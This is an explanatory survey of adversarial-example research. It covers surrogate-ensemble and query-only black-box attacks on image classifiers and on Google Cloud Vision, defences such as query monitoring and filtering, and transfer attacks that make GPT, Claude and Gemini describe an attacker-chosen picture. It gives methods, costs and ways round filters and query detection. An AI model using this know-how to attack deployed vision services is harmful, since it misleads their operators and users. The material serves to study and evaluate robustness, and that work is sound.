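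Later attacks used many more surrogates. A different team, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), used up to 64 in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* and found that each doubling added a roughly constant number of percentage points to the targeted success rate. Plain averaging over that many surrogates can leave almost no gradient to follow, so they used an optimiser that favours directions common to the surrogates. The approach also works on commercial models that describe images. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) also queries the target and uses its responses to adjust the weights of about 20 surrogates. It needed three queries on average for a successful targeted attack.

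### Choosing a surrogate

An attack can fit its surrogate so closely that it works poorly on other models. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made untargeted examples on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. Examples made with ten small gradient steps fooled that network 99.6% of the time, compared with 49.2% for a single FGSM step. On VGG-16, the single step did better, fooling the network 54.6% of the time compared with 36.5% for the ten steps. Correcting each step with gradients from nearby points, and carrying over some of the previous step's direction, raised the ten-step figure on VGG-16 to 70.8%. But the improved examples fooled a vision transformer, which has a very different design, only 31.9% of the time.

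The evidence is mixed on whether robust models make better surrogates. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that examples made on adversarially trained networks transfer more widely, because such networks rely on more general features. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compared ten defended CIFAR-10 models and found that the more robust ones were not better surrogates. Both could be right, since the first compares defended surrogates with ordinary ones, while the second compares only defended ones. Ten models are also too few to rule out a moderate effect.

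A low transfer rate is weak evidence that a target is safe, because an attacker who fails with one surrogate can try another. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that an attack's success depended on the pairing of surrogate and target, and was higher when both had started from the same pretrained network.

An attack that fools one vulnerable model may not fool another. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then changed two central pixels in every picture so that the pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A linear classifier can't use this clue, but the quadratic one came to depend on it. Both models remained easy to fool. An ordinary gradient step fooled the linear classifier, and flipping the signs of the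 two pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack worked on the other model.

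## Attacking Google Cloud Vision with queries alone

An attacker can also estimate the gradient from the target's answers to queries, without using a surrogate. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used this method against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. They changed each pixel in a photograph of skiers by at most a tenth of the brightness range, and the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. Its other labels included "snow" and "ice", but none mentioned skiing.

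Cloud Vision was a harder target than the Google service that Papernot and colleagues had attacked two years earlier, which trained a model on a small data set that the customer supplied. Google had trained Cloud Vision on large amounts of its own data and didn't publish the list of possible labels, and the service returned scores only for the few labels it ranked highest. The skiers are a single example, so the success rates come from Inception-v3, an ImageNet network that Ilyas and colleagues ran themselves and treated as a black box.

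### Estimating a gradient from scores

Suppose the target returns every score, and let s(x) be the probability it gives to the attacker's chosen label for picture x. The obvious way to estimate the gradient of s is by finite differences, changing one value in the picture at a time and recording how s changes. Each value takes two queries, one with it brightened and one with it darkened, so a single gradient for a picture with 150,528 values takes 301,056 queries. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) reports that Google's service accepted 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate one gradient would take almost three hours, and PGD needs a new one at every step.

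Ilyas and colleagues instead changed all the values at once, in random directions. Each direction u is a list of random numbers, one per value, with mean 0 and variance 1. The attacker queries the picture moved a small distance σ along u and the same distance the opposite way. With m such pairs, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/(2mσ)) Σᵢ [ s(x + σuᵢ) − s(x − σuᵢ) ] uᵢ

If σ is small, the difference in brackets is about 2σ(g · uᵢ), where g is the true gradient of s. The estimate is therefore close to the average of (g · uᵢ)uᵢ. Entry j of that product is

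g₁u₁uⱼ + g₂u₂uⱼ + … + g_d u_d uⱼ

for a picture with d values. The entries of u are independent, so every term averages to zero except gⱼuⱼ², which averages to gⱼ. Over many directions, the estimate approaches the true gradient.

Suppose a picture has only two values, the true gradient is (2, −1), and the directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The queries show that the score rises at a rate of 1 along the first direction and 3 along the second. Multiplying each direction by its rate gives (1, 1) and (3, −3), and their average is the true gradient, (2, −1).

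This estimator comes from natural evolution strategies (NES), a method for optimising functions without using their derivatives. Its original justification is slightly different because NES maximises the average score over random points around x, and that average has a gradient even where the score itself jumps.

### Why 50 queries are enough for a step

Inception-v3's input images have 268,203 values, but Ilyas and colleagues used only 25 pairs of queries to estimate each gradient. Each estimate is very poor because 25 random directions capture, on average, only 25/268,203 of the gradient's squared length. The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about √(25/268,203), or roughly 0.01.

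But a single random direction typically has a cosine of only 0.002 with the gradient, and it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. The estimate is five times better aligned and almost always points in a direction that raises the score. The errors in successive estimates are also independent, so they tend to cancel while the progress adds up. If the gradient stayed the same throughout, 231 estimates would use 5,775 directions and together reach a cosine of about 0.15. With that alignment, an attack needs a perturbation several times larger than a white-box attack does, which a generous limit on perturbation size allows.

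Ilyas and colleagues set the budget at 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps out of 255, and ran PGD on the estimated gradients. They picked a wrong label at random for each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, and the attack produced that label for 99.2% of them. The median number of queries was 11,550, enough for 231 gradient estimates and about 2% of the number that finite differences would need to compute a single gradient for the same picture. At the time, Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries, after the first 2,500, for its detector of indecent images, so a typical attack at that price would have cost a little over $20.

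### Starting from the dog

Google Cloud Vision returns scores for only some labels. "Dog" was not among the labels for the original photograph of skiers, so the attacker had no "dog" score to compare after making small changes to it. Ilyas and colleagues solved this by starting from a photograph of a dog and turning it into the one of the skiers.

The attack keeps a box of allowed changes around the picture of the skiers. At first the box is so large that the dog photograph, clipped to fit inside it, still looks like a dog to the classifier. The attack then alternates between two steps:

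1. Shrink the box as far as possible while "dog" stays on the returned list, and clip the picture to the smaller box.
2. Estimate the gradient of the "dog" score and raise that score with a few PGD steps, which makes room for more shrinking.

On Inception-v3, the box shrank from 0.5 to 0.05 on each side. Although the attacker saw only the top label and its score, the attack made the model give the chosen label for 93.6% of pictures, with a median of 49,624 queries. For the skiers, where the final box was 0.1 on each side, *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that the attack needed about 170 gradient approximations and 20,000 queries. Google's scores didn't add up to one and probably weren't probabilities, but the attack needs only a score that rises with the service's confidence.

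If the target returns no scores, the attacker can estimate one from the labels. Ilyas and colleagues added faint random noise to a picture 50 times and recorded how often the classifier still returned the chosen label. A picture labelled "dog" in 45 of 50 noisy copies is probably further inside the "dog" region than one labelled "dog" in 30. Each score takes 50 queries and each gradient estimate takes 50 scores, so one estimate takes 2,500 queries. This version succeeded on 90% of 100 pictures, with a median of 2.7 million queries. Under Google's limit, that many queries would have taken 25 hours per picture.

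### Walking along the boundary

The Boundary Attack needs neither a score from the model nor one invented by the attacker. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) start an untargeted attack from random noise that the model doesn't label as it should label the original picture, and a targeted attack from a picture of the chosen class. Either attack then tries to get closer to the original picture while keeping the model's answer wrong.

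In each step, the attack first moves the image in a random direction while keeping its distance from the original the same. If the answer is still wrong, the attack moves the image slightly closer to the original and checks again. It undoes any move that brings back the right answer. It also adjusts the length of its steps. Over short distances, the boundary between right and wrong answers is nearly flat, so about half of all short sideways moves should keep the answer wrong. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the local curve of the boundary, and the attack shortens them.

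The Boundary Attack's results are about as good as those of white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, its typical perturbation was smaller than the Carlini-Wagner attack's. But it took an average of 1.2 million queries to converge, whereas Carlini-Wagner needed 16,000 outputs and the same number of gradients. An attacker who only wants an inconspicuous change can stop much earlier. In one example, after about 10,000 queries, people could clearly see a cat in a picture that the network still classified as a Dalmatian.

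Brendel and colleagues also attacked two Clarifai models, one for brand logos and one for celebrities, using only the names the models returned. Both were harder to fool than ImageNet networks. Most pictures needed much larger changes, which were sometimes visible as slight noise.

The Boundary Attack wastes information because it throws away every rejected move. HopSkipJump, the method that Chen and colleagues proposed, uses rejected moves too. It first finds a point x on the boundary by binary search between the original picture and a misclassified one. Then it tries B short steps of length δ in random directions u and computes

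v = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b

where φ is +1 if the answer is still wrong and −1 if it is right. Directions that lead into the wrong region count positively and the others negatively. Their sideways parts cancel, and what remains points straight away from the boundary, which is the direction a gradient would give there. The attack moves along v, deeper into the wrong region, and searches back towards the original picture for a new boundary point, usually a closer one.

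Here the label provides only one bit per query, but that bit is informative at the boundary because nearly all short steps anywhere else would return the same label. Chen and colleagues proved that if x lies on the boundary, the estimate points in the right direction on average as δ shrinks to zero.

With the same number of queries, HopSkipJump makes much smaller changes than the Boundary Attack. After 5,000 queries per picture in untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 distance was 2.30, equivalent to changing every color value by about 1.5 brightness steps. The Boundary Attack's was 31.95, or about 21 steps. Targeted attacks left larger changes even after 20,000 queries, with median distances of 10.95 for HopSkipJump and 40.92 for the Boundary Attack.

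### Guessing with squares

Random search is simpler still. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, add or subtract a randomly chosen direction from a fixed set, in a program of fewer than 20 lines that they also tried on Google Cloud Vision. Square Attack, which AutoAttack includes as its black-box member, works on the same principle but makes better guesses. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, begin by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, every colour moves up or down by the full budget at random. Then they repeat three steps:

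1. Choose a square at a random position.
2. For each colour, set the change throughout the square to either +ε or −ε at random.
3. Query the model. Keep the new square if it reduces the right label's lead over the strongest wrong one, and otherwise restore the old values.

The squares start at 5% of the picture's area and shrink on a fixed schedule. The attack checks only whether each guess helped, without estimating a gradient.

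The shape of the guessed change strongly affects how many queries an attack needs. Convolutional networks apply small filters to patches of neighbouring pixels, and a square contains more complete patches than any other shape of the same area. On ResNet-50, successful attacks took an average of 73 queries with squares of uniform colour changes, but 401 when the attack changed the same number of scattered pixels independently. On VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the opening stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the pictures.

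The table compares these attacks on ImageNet networks: ResNet-50 for the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, and Inception-v3 for the rest.

| Attack | Answers used | Goal and budget | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | All scores | Chosen label, 0.05 | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% |
| NES from a target picture | Top label and its score | Chosen label, 0.05 | 49,624 (median) | 93.6% |
| NES with invented scores | Top label | Chosen label, 0.05 | 2.7 million (median) | 90% |
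| Boundary Attack | Top label | Any wrong label, smallest change found | 1.2 million (average) | – |
| HopSkipJump | Top label | Any wrong label, 16/255 | 1,000 (limit) | about 50% |
| Square Attack | All scores | Any wrong label, 0.05 | 24 (median), 197 (average) | 99.7% |

Much of the gap between NES and Square Attack comes from their different goals, since an untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any of the 999 wrong labels.

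### Black-box attacks meet adversarial training

All the ImageNet networks in the table had only ordinary training. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, ran 13 black-box attacks on two versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, with a budget of 4/255 and 5,000 ImageNet pictures. Nine relied on surrogates alone, two on queries alone, and two on both. Eleven of the 13 changed the ordinary network's answer on more than 40% of the pictures. The most successful attack on the adversarially trained network, Square Attack, changed its answer on 16.06% of the pictures, compared with 79.04% for the ordinary network.

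More queries barely helped, but allowing larger perturbations did. At 16/255, Square Attack and two other attacks succeeded more than 20% of the time against the same network. Newer defences did better than plain adversarial training. On Swin-L, a large transformer that was one of the most robust ImageNet models available, Square Attack succeeded only 8.65% of the time, even though it doesn't need a surrogate that resembles the target.

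These figures make the models' robust accuracy look higher than it is. AutoAttack, which had access to the weights, succeeded on 43.84% of pictures against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and on 25.98% against Swin-L. The black-box attacks miss well over half of these errors. Adversarial training does protect against an outsider who can make only a few queries, but it protects much less if the weights leak.

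Commercial services may also be harder to attack than published results suggest. By 2025, papers were reporting success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. In *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025) ran attacks on cloud services instead of local models and found them less effective than those papers had reported. They attribute the difference to several common mistakes in earlier experiments.

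### Watching the queries

The queries themselves can reveal an attack. To estimate one gradient on Inception-v3, NES sends 50 copies of a picture that typically differ by less than one brightness step, which few honest customers would do. Chen and colleagues point out that a service could treat a burst of similar queries as fraud. This defense depends on the queries being numerous and similar, so an attack that succeeds within a couple of dozen queries is hard to detect. An attacker can also divide the queries among several accounts, and a surrogate attack may need no queries at all.

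A service can also interfere with its answers, for example by adding noise. Many services process a picture before classifying it. Djilani and colleagues cite work by Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, which found that attacks were up to seven times less effective when they ignored this step, but that attacks designed to account for it easily overcame the problem.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

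Many security practitioners think this effort goes into the wrong problem. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, so companies have had little reason to prioritise defences against adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example.

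Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained 9,000 phishing pages that had left a security company's deep-learning detector uncertain in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in its training data. They looked closely at a few of the others and found tricks that have been around for decades. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and relied only on its knowledge of phishing.

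They also object that a classifier is rarely the whole system. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and the final decision isn't immediate. An attacker who can't tell which layer caught a message, or when, has no clear score to guide further changes.

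An attacker may need little sophistication to fool an image service. *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019) reports that changes such as adding noise, rotating the image or removing colour fooled the services of Google, Microsoft and Clarifai almost every time, and Amazon's about half the time. This supports Gilmer and colleagues' point that many real attackers don't need to be subtle. The argument continues in network security, where *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks impractical because intruders can't see a detector's weights and usually can't query it either.

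There is good evidence of what attackers commonly do but weaker evidence of what they never do, because someone who evades a filter with an adversarial example has no reason to report it, and the filter's owner may not notice. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they "cannot prove it (yet)". Their case also rests partly on cost, including the cost of human expertise, which is falling. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave AI agents written descriptions of four attacks on medical prediction models, including FGSM through a surrogate and a simplified boundary walk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each implemented all four correctly in all 18 of their runs, for totals of $12 and $8 respectively. The agents were following instructions against small models, which is far from attacking a guarded service, but the mathematics is no longer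 much of a barrier.

Whether an attack uses gradients may also be the wrong way to distinguish research attacks from real ones. A participant at the seminar that led to the paper summarized the practitioners' view as "real attackers guess". Square Attack also guesses, and keeps whatever works. It differs from the phishing tricks mainly because it needs a score and permission to query the model repeatedly. When a gradient is available, it makes the guessing more efficient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that the gradient identified the important places to change in a file, so trying many more candidates at each step added little.

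Worst-case tests are useful however criminals behave, because they can reveal weaknesses that no incident database would show. An evaluator who tried only random noise would conclude that most classifiers were stable. Even a gradient attack can make a classifier look more robust than it is when the gradient is masked. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts left Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network with 36.0% accuracy, whereas a single run of Square Attack left it with 2.4%. A company deciding what to fix this year should probably start with the phishing tricks, but their popularity doesn't show that its classifier is sound.

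## Images that make GPT, Claude and Gemini describe something else

A chatbot that can read images answers in sentences, without a list of labels or scores, so a query attack like the one on Cloud Vision has no score to raise. Most recent attacks on these systems use surrogates instead, and send nothing to the target until the altered picture is finished. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (August 2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues tested such an attack on five commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They changed each brightness value in a photograph by at most 16 of its 255 steps and asked the models to describe the result. By their measure, 66.7% of the descriptions matched a different photograph chosen in advance.

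### Moving one picture's features towards another's

A multimodal large language model (the "MLLM" in the title) usually has a vision encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers called features, and a language model, which reads those features along with the user's question. Companies keep the encoders of their commercial models secret, but anyone can download good open ones. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar features.

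An attacker with open encoders can choose a target picture t instead of a wrong label, and solve

minimise D₁(x + δ, t) + D₂(x + δ, t) + … + D_M(x + δ, t) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where D_m is the distance between the two pictures' features in encoder m. If the language model receives features typical of a street market, it will probably describe a street market, whatever a person sees in the picture.

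Jia and colleagues call their attack IAU-FOA. It uses three versions of CLIP, the encoder DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions, and InternVL3-1B, a small multimodal model. It runs PGD against them for 300 steps of 1/255, with a budget of 16/255.

The distance D has two parts because encoders like CLIP produce one feature vector for the whole picture and another for each small patch. The first part is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two whole-picture vectors. For the second, the attack sorts each picture's patch vectors into ten groups of similar vectors, averages each group, and matches the altered picture's groups with the target's.

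The matching uses optimal transport, a method for moving weight from one set of points to another with the lowest total penalty. Each group starts with a tenth of the weight, and dissimilar pairs carry a higher penalty. In a simpler example, each picture has only two groups, each with half the weight. Group A of the altered picture has a similarity of 0.9 with the target's group 1 and 0.3 with its group 2. Group B, a piece of background, has similarities of only 0.2 and 0.1. If all the weight has to move, the best matching pairs A with 1 and B with 2, so half the weight goes to a pair with a similarity of only 0.1. Jia and colleagues therefore let badly matched groups send less than their share. With their settings, A and 1 carry about 85% of the weight, and B and 2 about 7%.

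### Getting the result to work on unseen encoders

A perturbation can fit the five surrogates too closely. To prevent this, IAU-FOA averages each gradient over five copies of the altered picture, with the brightness multiplied by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 and the red, green and blue values multiplied by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5. This is Expectation over Transformation again, applied to exposure and colour, and it makes the perturbation more likely to still work after whatever processing a company applies before its encoder. Other attacks use random crops for the same purpose.

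As it runs, the attack also gives more weight in the next gradient to any encoder in which the altered picture's similarity to the target has just risen by a larger ratio than in the others.

Jia and colleagues removed these parts one at a time, using 100 pairs of pictures and six commercial models slightly older than the main five. The full attack succeeded 85.5% of the time. The rate fell to 67.5% without the brightness and colour changes and to 69.2% without the patch matching. The refinements mattered much less. The rate was 81.2% with complete matching of every group, 80.0% with equal weights for all encoders, and 81.7% with random weights. The rule for choosing the weights therefore adds under four points over random weights, a small difference for a sample of this size.

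The small sample also makes the attack look more effective than it is. On the same six models, the full attack succeeded on 75.0% of 1,000 pairs, about ten points less. Jia and colleagues had also used 100 pairs to choose settings such as the number of groups, which may explain part of the difference.

### Five models, 1,000 pairs of pictures

For the main test, Jia and colleagues paired 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks with 1,000 random target photographs from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Each commercial model described the altered and target pictures in at most 25 words each. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or higher counted as a success. The table compares IAU-FOA with two earlier attacks from 2026 under the same budget.

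| Model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

The average gain over MPCAttack is 21.5 points, but most of it comes from the GPT models, where the success rate roughly doubled. On Claude and Gemini the earlier attacks already worked well, and the gain was 7 to 10 points.

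Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. IAU-FOA succeeded on 67.2% of pairs against GPT-5.4 and 69.6% against GPT-5.5, more than against any GPT-5.6 model. It also fooled Claude Opus 5 less often than Opus 4.8, against which it succeeded 82.2% of the time. But it fooled Gemini 3.7 Flash slightly more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 81.2% compared with 77.6%. Outsiders can't tell whether these differences come from the encoders, the processing before them or the language models.

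The attack does not succeed mainly on pairs of pictures that were already alike. On the six older models, the original and target pictures had an average CLIP similarity of 0.475 when the attack succeeded and 0.466 when it failed.

### From M-Attack to O-Attack

This line of work grew quickly after M-Attack in 2025, which matched random crops of the altered picture to the target. The title of the M-Attack paper gives a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The attack does much worse against later models. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) retested it and reported success rates of 23.4% on GPT-5.4 and 49.2% on Claude Opus 4.6.

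M-Attack-V2, from early 2026, averages over more crops at each step and adds more pictures similar to the target. Yuan and colleagues' own method, FRA-Attack, matches only the components of the patch features that change quickly from patch to patch, because the slow ones mostly repeat what the whole-picture vector already contains. In the input gradient, it instead weakens the fine detail, which is more likely to be peculiar to one encoder. It multiplies a gradient component at relative frequency d, from 0 for the slowest to 1 for the fastest, by (1 − d)^1.5, so a component halfway up the scale keeps about 35% of its size.

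M-Attack had an average success rate of 34.7% on six commercial models, compared with 53.3% for M-Attack-V2 and 59.9% for FRA-Attack, all with the same three CLIP encoders and a budget of 16/255. Yuan and colleagues turned off M-Attack-V2's search for similar target pictures to limit each attack to one target, so its usual version might have come closer to FRA-Attack.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) introduced O-Attack, which also needs only three CLIP encoders. It matches features from several late layers, whereas earlier attacks mostly match those from an encoder's final layer. It pulls the picture towards both the target and written captions of it. It also switches off random units during the attack and penalises differences between the encoders' measures of how close the picture is to the target. On ten commercial models it averaged 77.1%, ranging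 from 62.3% on MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on Grok 4.3.

That looks better than IAU-FOA, but neither team tested the other's attack. Both teams tested three of the same target models and ran MPCAttack with a budget of 16/255 and, judging from their descriptions, the same five encoders.

| Model | MPCAttack, Jia's test | MPCAttack, Nie's test | IAU-FOA | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 43.5% | 67.2% | 77.2% |
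| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.1% | 76.7% | 74.4% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.5% | 77.6% | 78.9% | 80.9% |

The same attack scored 4.5 to 14.6 points higher in Nie and colleagues' test. This difference is larger than O-Attack's lead over IAU-FOA on Claude and Gemini but smaller on GPT-5.4, so the two papers don't show which attack is stronger.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a method that covers parts of a picture, records how a model's description changes, and concentrates the perturbation on the parts that matter most. It reports higher peaks, of up to 93% without querying the target and up to 97% with some queries. These are the best cases among GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so they are not comparable with the averages above.

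### Why models from different companies fail together

The usual explanation is that encoders trained on similar data for similar tasks come to represent pictures in similar ways. Nie and colleagues tested this with a statistic that is high when two encoders agree on which pictures resemble which. They compared two CLIP encoders with the encoders of two open multimodal models, LLaVA 1.6 and InternVL 3.5. The late layers were substantially similar, and O-Attack uses some layers before the last ones because those layers matched better.

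The commercial models' encoders seem to share some directions with the CLIP encoders, and attacks with fewer surrogates support this indirectly. When Yuan and colleagues used one CLIP encoder instead of three, FRA-Attack's average success on three commercial models fell from 60% to about 14%. An ensemble favours directions that its members share, as it did with the ImageNet classifiers. But the drop also depends on the method, because O-Attack's success fell only from 81.4% to 60.0% with the same change.

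Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found a limit to this similarity when they mapped where ten vision encoders focus in the same picture. The maps differed greatly, so an attacker can waste much of the perturbation on areas that the target mostly ignores. The two findings are compatible, since two encoders can both identify sheep in a picture while relying on different parts of it. For GPT, Claude and Gemini, though, the shared weakness is an inference from successful attacks, and nobody outside the companies has compared their encoders directly.

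### Can people see the change?

Success depends heavily on the budget. The table gives averages over three commercial models for FRA-Attack and six for O-Attack.

| Budget | FRA-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% | – |
| 8/255 | 28.3% | 47.7% |
| 12/255 | – | 67.3% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% | 81.4% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% | – |

FRA-Attack almost never works when each pixel can change by at most 4/255, the usual limit for testing robust ImageNet classifiers. Jia, Yuan, Nie and their colleagues all ran their main tests at 16/255, four times that limit.

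The papers describe the altered pictures as close to the originals, but none reports a test with human viewers. The available evidence suggests that a change of 16/255 is often visible to someone who looks for it. Structural similarity between the original and altered pictures averaged 0.77 in the three examples that Jia and colleagues measured, on a scale where 1 means identical. Nie and colleagues' perturbations moved each value by about 9 steps on average. The main subject stays easy to recognise, but smooth areas such as sky probably show a faint texture. At 8/255 the texture should be much harder to notice, and at 4/255 nearly invisible. Yuan and colleagues say that 32/255 is far above what researchers normally consider imperceptible.

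Some of the models' descriptions also mentioned something odd. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 called one of Nie and colleagues' pictures a "distorted, glitched image" and then described the boats that the attack had put there.

### What counts as a success

An attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeds if the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen label. When a model writes a description instead, it may only partly match what the attacker wanted, so researchers have to decide how close a match counts as success. Yuan and colleagues counted FRA-Attack's successes at four such thresholds.

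| Model | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.3% | 46.9% | 33.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.1% | 72.9% | 57.3% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9% | 67.4% | 45.5% | 5.2% |

The same pictures could therefore be reported as a 94% or a 12% success rate against Claude Opus 4.6. The highest threshold is probably too strict, because it requires descriptions that are nearly identical in meaning, and two honest descriptions of the same photograph might not meet it. Yuan and colleagues don't report how often they would. A threshold of 0.5 is lenient, because the instructions that all three teams gave to GPT-4o reserve scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for descriptions with the same subject but missing details or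 a different perspective. Jia and colleagues also count a score of exactly 0.5 as a success, while the other two teams don't. If GPT-4o often gives round numbers, this raises their success rate somewhat.

The instructions also tell GPT-4o not to penalise extra information unless it contradicts the other description. This matters because many altered pictures lead models to describe the target's main subject along with details from the original. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a motorboat so that models would describe sheep in a field. Most models mentioned sheep but put them in a truck, a trailer or a bus, and several read the name "Yamaha" on the side. When the original showed a toy fire engine and the target showed geese, the models often described geese beside a brightly coloured dock.

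Yuan and colleagues also used a cruder check that relies less on a judge. They extracted up to three nouns from each target description and looked for them in the model's description of the altered picture. For GPT-5.4, at least one noun appeared 73% of the time, a majority of them 52% and all of them 20%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 92%, 76% and 28%. Like the similarity scores, these results show that the attack usually gets something from the target into the description, but seldom everything.

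Nie and colleagues also asked six models ordinary questions about the original pictures. Accuracy fell from 60.7% on unaltered pictures to 16.1% on altered ones. They scored the answers against existing human answers instead of relying on a judge to rate similarity. The drop shows that the models could no longer identify much of what was in the original pictures, though it doesn't show that they identified the target instead.

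False successes seem rare on most models. Yuan and colleagues ran four weak older attacks on 12 models, and on 11 of them no attack scored more than 2%. On the open model Gemma 3 27B, the same attacks scored 9% to 16%, and 4% to 10% at the strictest threshold. Attacks that fail on the other 11 models are unlikely to work that well on one, so Gemma's descriptions or the way they were scored probably produced accidental matches. Running the same test with unaltered pictures would show how many.

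### Reasoning and simple filters

Letting a model reason before it answers makes little difference to how often these attacks succeed. With reasoning switched on, FRA-Attack's success rate went from 44.5% to 46.1% of pairs on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6, and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts the model's visual features, and that later reasoning can't recover information those features no longer contain. Nie and colleagues found that high reasoning effort raised O-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 from 64% to 70%. This increase is too small to show that reasoning makes models easier to fool, but there is no sign that it protects them.

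Filtering the picture first can help more, depending on the filter. Jia and colleagues tried six filters on the older commercial models. Without filtering, IAU-FOA had succeeded against these models 85.5% of the time. JPEG compression lowered the success rate only to 80.3%, and storing each colour with 4 bits instead of 8 lowered it to 77.8%. Replacing each pixel with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood reduced it to 60.5%. The most effective filter, a trained network called DISCO that rebuilds the picture, reduced it to 58.7%.

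A slight blur did far more against FRA-Attack, cutting its success rate from 43% to 3% on GPT-5.4, from 82% to 29% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 55% to 22% on Gemini 3 Flash. Cropping the edges and enlarging the rest did not lower the rates, which were then 59%, 83% and 63%.

All these figures are for attackers who didn't know about the filter. IAU-FOA already averages its gradient over five versions of each picture, and an attacker who expected a blur could add blurred versions to that average. Athalye and colleagues broke random resizing and padding in much the same way in 2018, so a filter would probably give less protection than was measured here against an attacker who knew about it.

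## Training on wrongly labelled adversarial images

Adversarial images made to fool one network often fool others, including commercial models whose internals the attacker has never seen. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that this happens because networks trained on similar data learn the same faint patterns, which help to classify ordinary pictures but which a small perturbation can reverse.

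"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" takes its main evidence from a training set of altered pictures. The researchers changed each picture until a network classified it as a different class, then labelled it with that wrong class. To a person, every label in the set looks wrong. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

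### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. They scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

A useful feature is also robust if it stays useful after an attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows:

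average of [ minimum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

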